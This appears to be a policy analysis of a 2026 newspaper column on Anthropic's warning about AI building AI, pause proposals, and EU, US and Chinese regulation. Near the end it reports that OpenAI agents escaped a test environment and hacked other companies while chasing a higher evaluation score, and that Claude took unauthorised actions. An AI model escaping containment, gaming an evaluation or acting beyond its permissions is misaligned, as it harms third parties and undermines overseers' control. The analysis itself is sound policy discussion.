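The case for Singapore's testing expertise is also fairly good. Developers train and test their models mostly in English, and Singapore has the tools and the speakers of other languages to find problems they miss, such as a safeguard that fails in Malay. A country can do this testing without having a frontier developer.

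The main objection is that Singapore can discover such a failure but can't make anyone fix it. No leading frontier developer is based there; Anthropic has a Singapore office, but its headquarters are in San Francisco. One of the worries Teo listed was over-dependence on systems that countries "do not control and cannot fully inspect". Tham has argued that effective rules would have to come from the United States and China.

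Even Britain's access to new models has proved fragile, though its institute is larger than Singapore's and has tested frontier models for longer. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report in the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release. The administration later changed its mind. Singapore would have little recourse if Washington made the same request about its institute.

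The air hub analogy is weaker than it looks because aviation has binding treaties, and a country can ban an airline it considers unsafe. Teo may see this gap too. In September 2026, she said that AI might eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's and that no country could tackle the problem alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*).

The objection omits that Singapore could pass a law on which AI systems its banks, hospitals and public agencies may use, and require test results from their suppliers. A developer might decide that the market was too small to bother with, but many would probably comply if the tests matched those of larger countries. Singapore's work on common testing methods would then matter more than it does now, because companies would have a legal reason to use them.

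## Tham's 2026 column on a pause in AI development

Tham's column of 16 June 2026 responds to a report that Anthropic published on 4 June about AI systems doing more and more of the work of building AI. Tham argues as follows:

1. Anthropic's warning is valid, although the company is an unreliable messenger.
2. A coordinated pause won't happen, because nobody expects their rivals to stop.
3. Safety rules will therefore have to do the work.
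4. The European Union has the best rules, but only American and Chinese rules would be effective, because those countries lead AI research.
5. American testing is voluntary and China lacks even that, so people could lose control of AI unless governments adopt "tough, EU-style regulations" or make model evaluations mandatory.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that this might never happen but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Tham put it more strongly, writing that Anthropic said AI had begun building itself and that humans were no longer its primary builders.

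She also writes that Anthropic "called for a global pause". Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and expected to slow or pause itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Later in the column, Tham more accurately refers to a call to "consider" a pause. The less accurate wording was common in the press, as in TechCentral.ie's headline *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

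### The figures

Tham copied most of Anthropic's numbers correctly, but some of them mean less than she suggests.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its production codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, though engineers still direct and review much of the work. Tham mistakenly adds that Claude is driving "an eightfold increase in engineering productivity". That figure is the increase in lines of code per engineer per day since 2024, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median guess was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thought even that was somewhat high.

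The 76% figure is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier. In Tham's example, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the cause, finishing in about two hours what would normally take two or three days. Tham omits that another copy of Claude judged the results, counting a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. AI judges make mistakes, as Singapore's multilingual tests showed, and the mix of tasks changes over time. Still, these problems would have to be severe to explain a rise of 50 percentage points.

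The 52-fold speed-up comes from a fixed test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible without failing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself. Anthropic warns against reading that figure as a real-world training speed-up.

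Tham also writes that Claude "autonomously" fixed more than 800 complex errors. Anthropic says an engineer oversaw Claude as it made 800 fixes, which greatly reduced one class of error. The engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the work.

### Is AI building itself?

These figures support the claim that AI does a large and growing share of the work of building AI. They don't show recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds itself, because people set the goal in each case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, went further. Futurism quotes him as writing that Anthropic had shown "just faster coding — entirely under human control".

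Marcus's description leaves out Anthropic's evidence on research, which Tham doesn't discuss either. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

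Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by asking various models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time, so good human judgement was evidently still valuable in early 2026.

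Tham's "bottom line" from the data is that autonomous systems have cut human safety reviews to "dangerously short timeframes". None of the figures measure how long reviews take. Anthropic did report that human code review had become a bottleneck, which could pressure reviewers to hurry, but it gave no evidence that reviews had become shorter.

### The unreliable messenger

Tham gives several reasons to distrust Anthropic. The company was preparing for a stock market listing at a valuation of around US$1 trillion, its warning also advertised Claude, and a government-enforced pause would hurt smaller firms more than a company that already had top models and customers. Like Tham's column, a commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) pointed out this conflict of interest but did not dismiss the warning because of it.

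This seems right, though most of the evidence is internal data that outsiders can't reproduce. The main exception is work by METR, an independent evaluation group, on the length of the software tasks that models can complete. Anthropic says this length is doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend.

Tham's charge of hypocrisy is weaker. She writes that Anthropic claims to oppose the military use of AI, yet reportedly sent engineers to the US National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had been selling Claude to American defence agencies well before 2026. Its dispute with the Pentagon that year was over two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

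### The case against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. As Tham says, no lab stopped and no government stepped in. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company that July. The letter is a useful but limited precedent for Anthropic's proposal, because it had no means of checking compliance and most of its signatories didn't run leading AI companies. Anthropic's proposal came from a leading developer and made verification a condition.

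Rivalry is a more serious obstacle. A lab that stops alone falls behind, so each lab has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to slow down. Anthropic agreed that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led. Tham applies the same reasoning to the United States and China, citing American chip export controls and Chinese subsidies for domestic chipmakers.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable technology to steal. This effect would be strongest while Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, and would weaken as they improve their own methods.

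Tham also says that AI training is easy to hide. Anthropic had said much the same, but the largest training runs still need tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed that such chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could compare the snapshots with the developer's records, while governments tracked chip sales to prevent secret stockpiles. This might catch a large undeclared training run, but it would be less useful for detecting AI agents that improve algorithms through many small experiments, because those experiments could look like ordinary commercial computing.

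Anthropic cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify complex agreements. The treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Tham replies that it collapsed in 2019 after years of accusations. But by 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, and Washington did not publicly accuse Russia of violating it until 2014. An AI agreement that held for even a few years could be valuable if researchers used the time well. The two governments also distrusted each other when they signed, which is why they wanted inspections.

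The better objection to the analogy is that missiles are easier to count than training runs, and that both countries kept many other nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself noted that such systems took decades to build, and wrote, "We don't have that long."

Tham concedes that a verified framework is "possible in principle" but concludes that a coordinated slowdown is "impossible". She probably means that a slowdown is technically feasible but politically hopeless, which is consistent. However, an ignored letter and a treaty that lasted three decades show only that agreement would be difficult. Her own remedy faces some of the same political obstacles, because a strict American law could also let China catch up, but Congress could pass it without first getting Beijing to agree.

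According to NUS School of Computing's *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention*, NUS professor Jungpil Hahn asked what a pause would be for and argued that, without criteria for ending it, a pause would be little more than a deferral. Tham doesn't raise this problem. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for starting and lifting it, but hadn't proposed any.

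### European rules

Tham calls the EU AI Act the "gold standard". She is right that it bans social scoring and the scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Her third example is synthetic voices that impersonate people's contacts to sell loans or extract personal data. The Act does not list this among its bans, though its prohibition on harmful deception could cover some cases. The maximum fine she gives, €35 million or 7% of global turnover, whichever is higher, is correct for banned practices.

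The Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" are much more relevant to Anthropic's warning than the bans are. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, so the EU already has a form of the mandatory evaluation that Tham wants. The maximum fine for these developers is lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

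The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August. The European Commission gained the power to fine the makers of those models in August 2026, after Tham's column. Most rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, were also due in August 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

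Tham thinks the Act offers "little consolation" because Europe isn't a leader in AI. This underrates the Act, since American and Chinese companies must also comply if they offer their models in the EU. A bigger weakness is that the Act does much less to regulate models that companies keep for their own use, and an AI system could be improving its successor long before anyone sells that system.

### American and Chinese rules

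Tham writes that American officials and partners will get 30 days to evaluate frontier models before public launch. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is narrower. Developers may give the government access for "up to 30 days" before they release a model to "other trusted partners", and that release could come well before the public one. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not mention AI systems building their successors. The scheme is voluntary, like Singapore's guidance, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

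Yet Tham's own column describes Washington restricting AI models through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline everywhere. Tham treats this as another episode in the arms race, but it also shows that the US government can force a frontier model off the market within days.

She also leaves out American state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. They must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That requirement is more directly relevant to Anthropic's warning than most of the EU rules Tham praises.

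Tham's statement that China lacks even voluntary guard rails is wrong. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says Beijing has "veto power" over the AI products its citizens can use.

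Tham would have made a stronger argument if she had written that China's rules address the wrong danger. They mostly cover political content and social stability, and they exempt research on systems that a company does not offer to the public. A model could avoid every forbidden subject and still be good at hacking or at designing its successor.

### US testing policy since June

The American scheme soon became less voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies could hardly refuse these requests after what had happened to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises Trump,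 but OpenAI's announcement confirms that the government asked for the limited release.

The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

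Congress has considered binding rules. On 4 June, the day of Anthropic's report, House members released a bipartisan bill that would require audits of leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). Like the House bill, it would override state AI laws.

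### The slowdown since June

Tham expected nobody to heed Anthropic's call even to consider a pause, but later events contradicted this part of her forecast. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused its model training in response. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped with the wording.

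Anthropic, too, paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, to add monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). Tham had told readers not to expect any company to pause unilaterally. These pauses were limited responses to security failures, so they are only weak evidence that a company would give up its competitive position. The petition's signatories agreed with her about the competition, saying no lab could risk slowing down alone.

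On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump described it only as "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called it industry self-regulation. The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is cooperation between the two governments Tham thought least likely to agree, though a hotline is far easier to accept than a limit on training.

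There was still no coordinated pause by early December. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Like Tham, he wants legislation that includes testing and audits. But he also wants evaluators working inside AI companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
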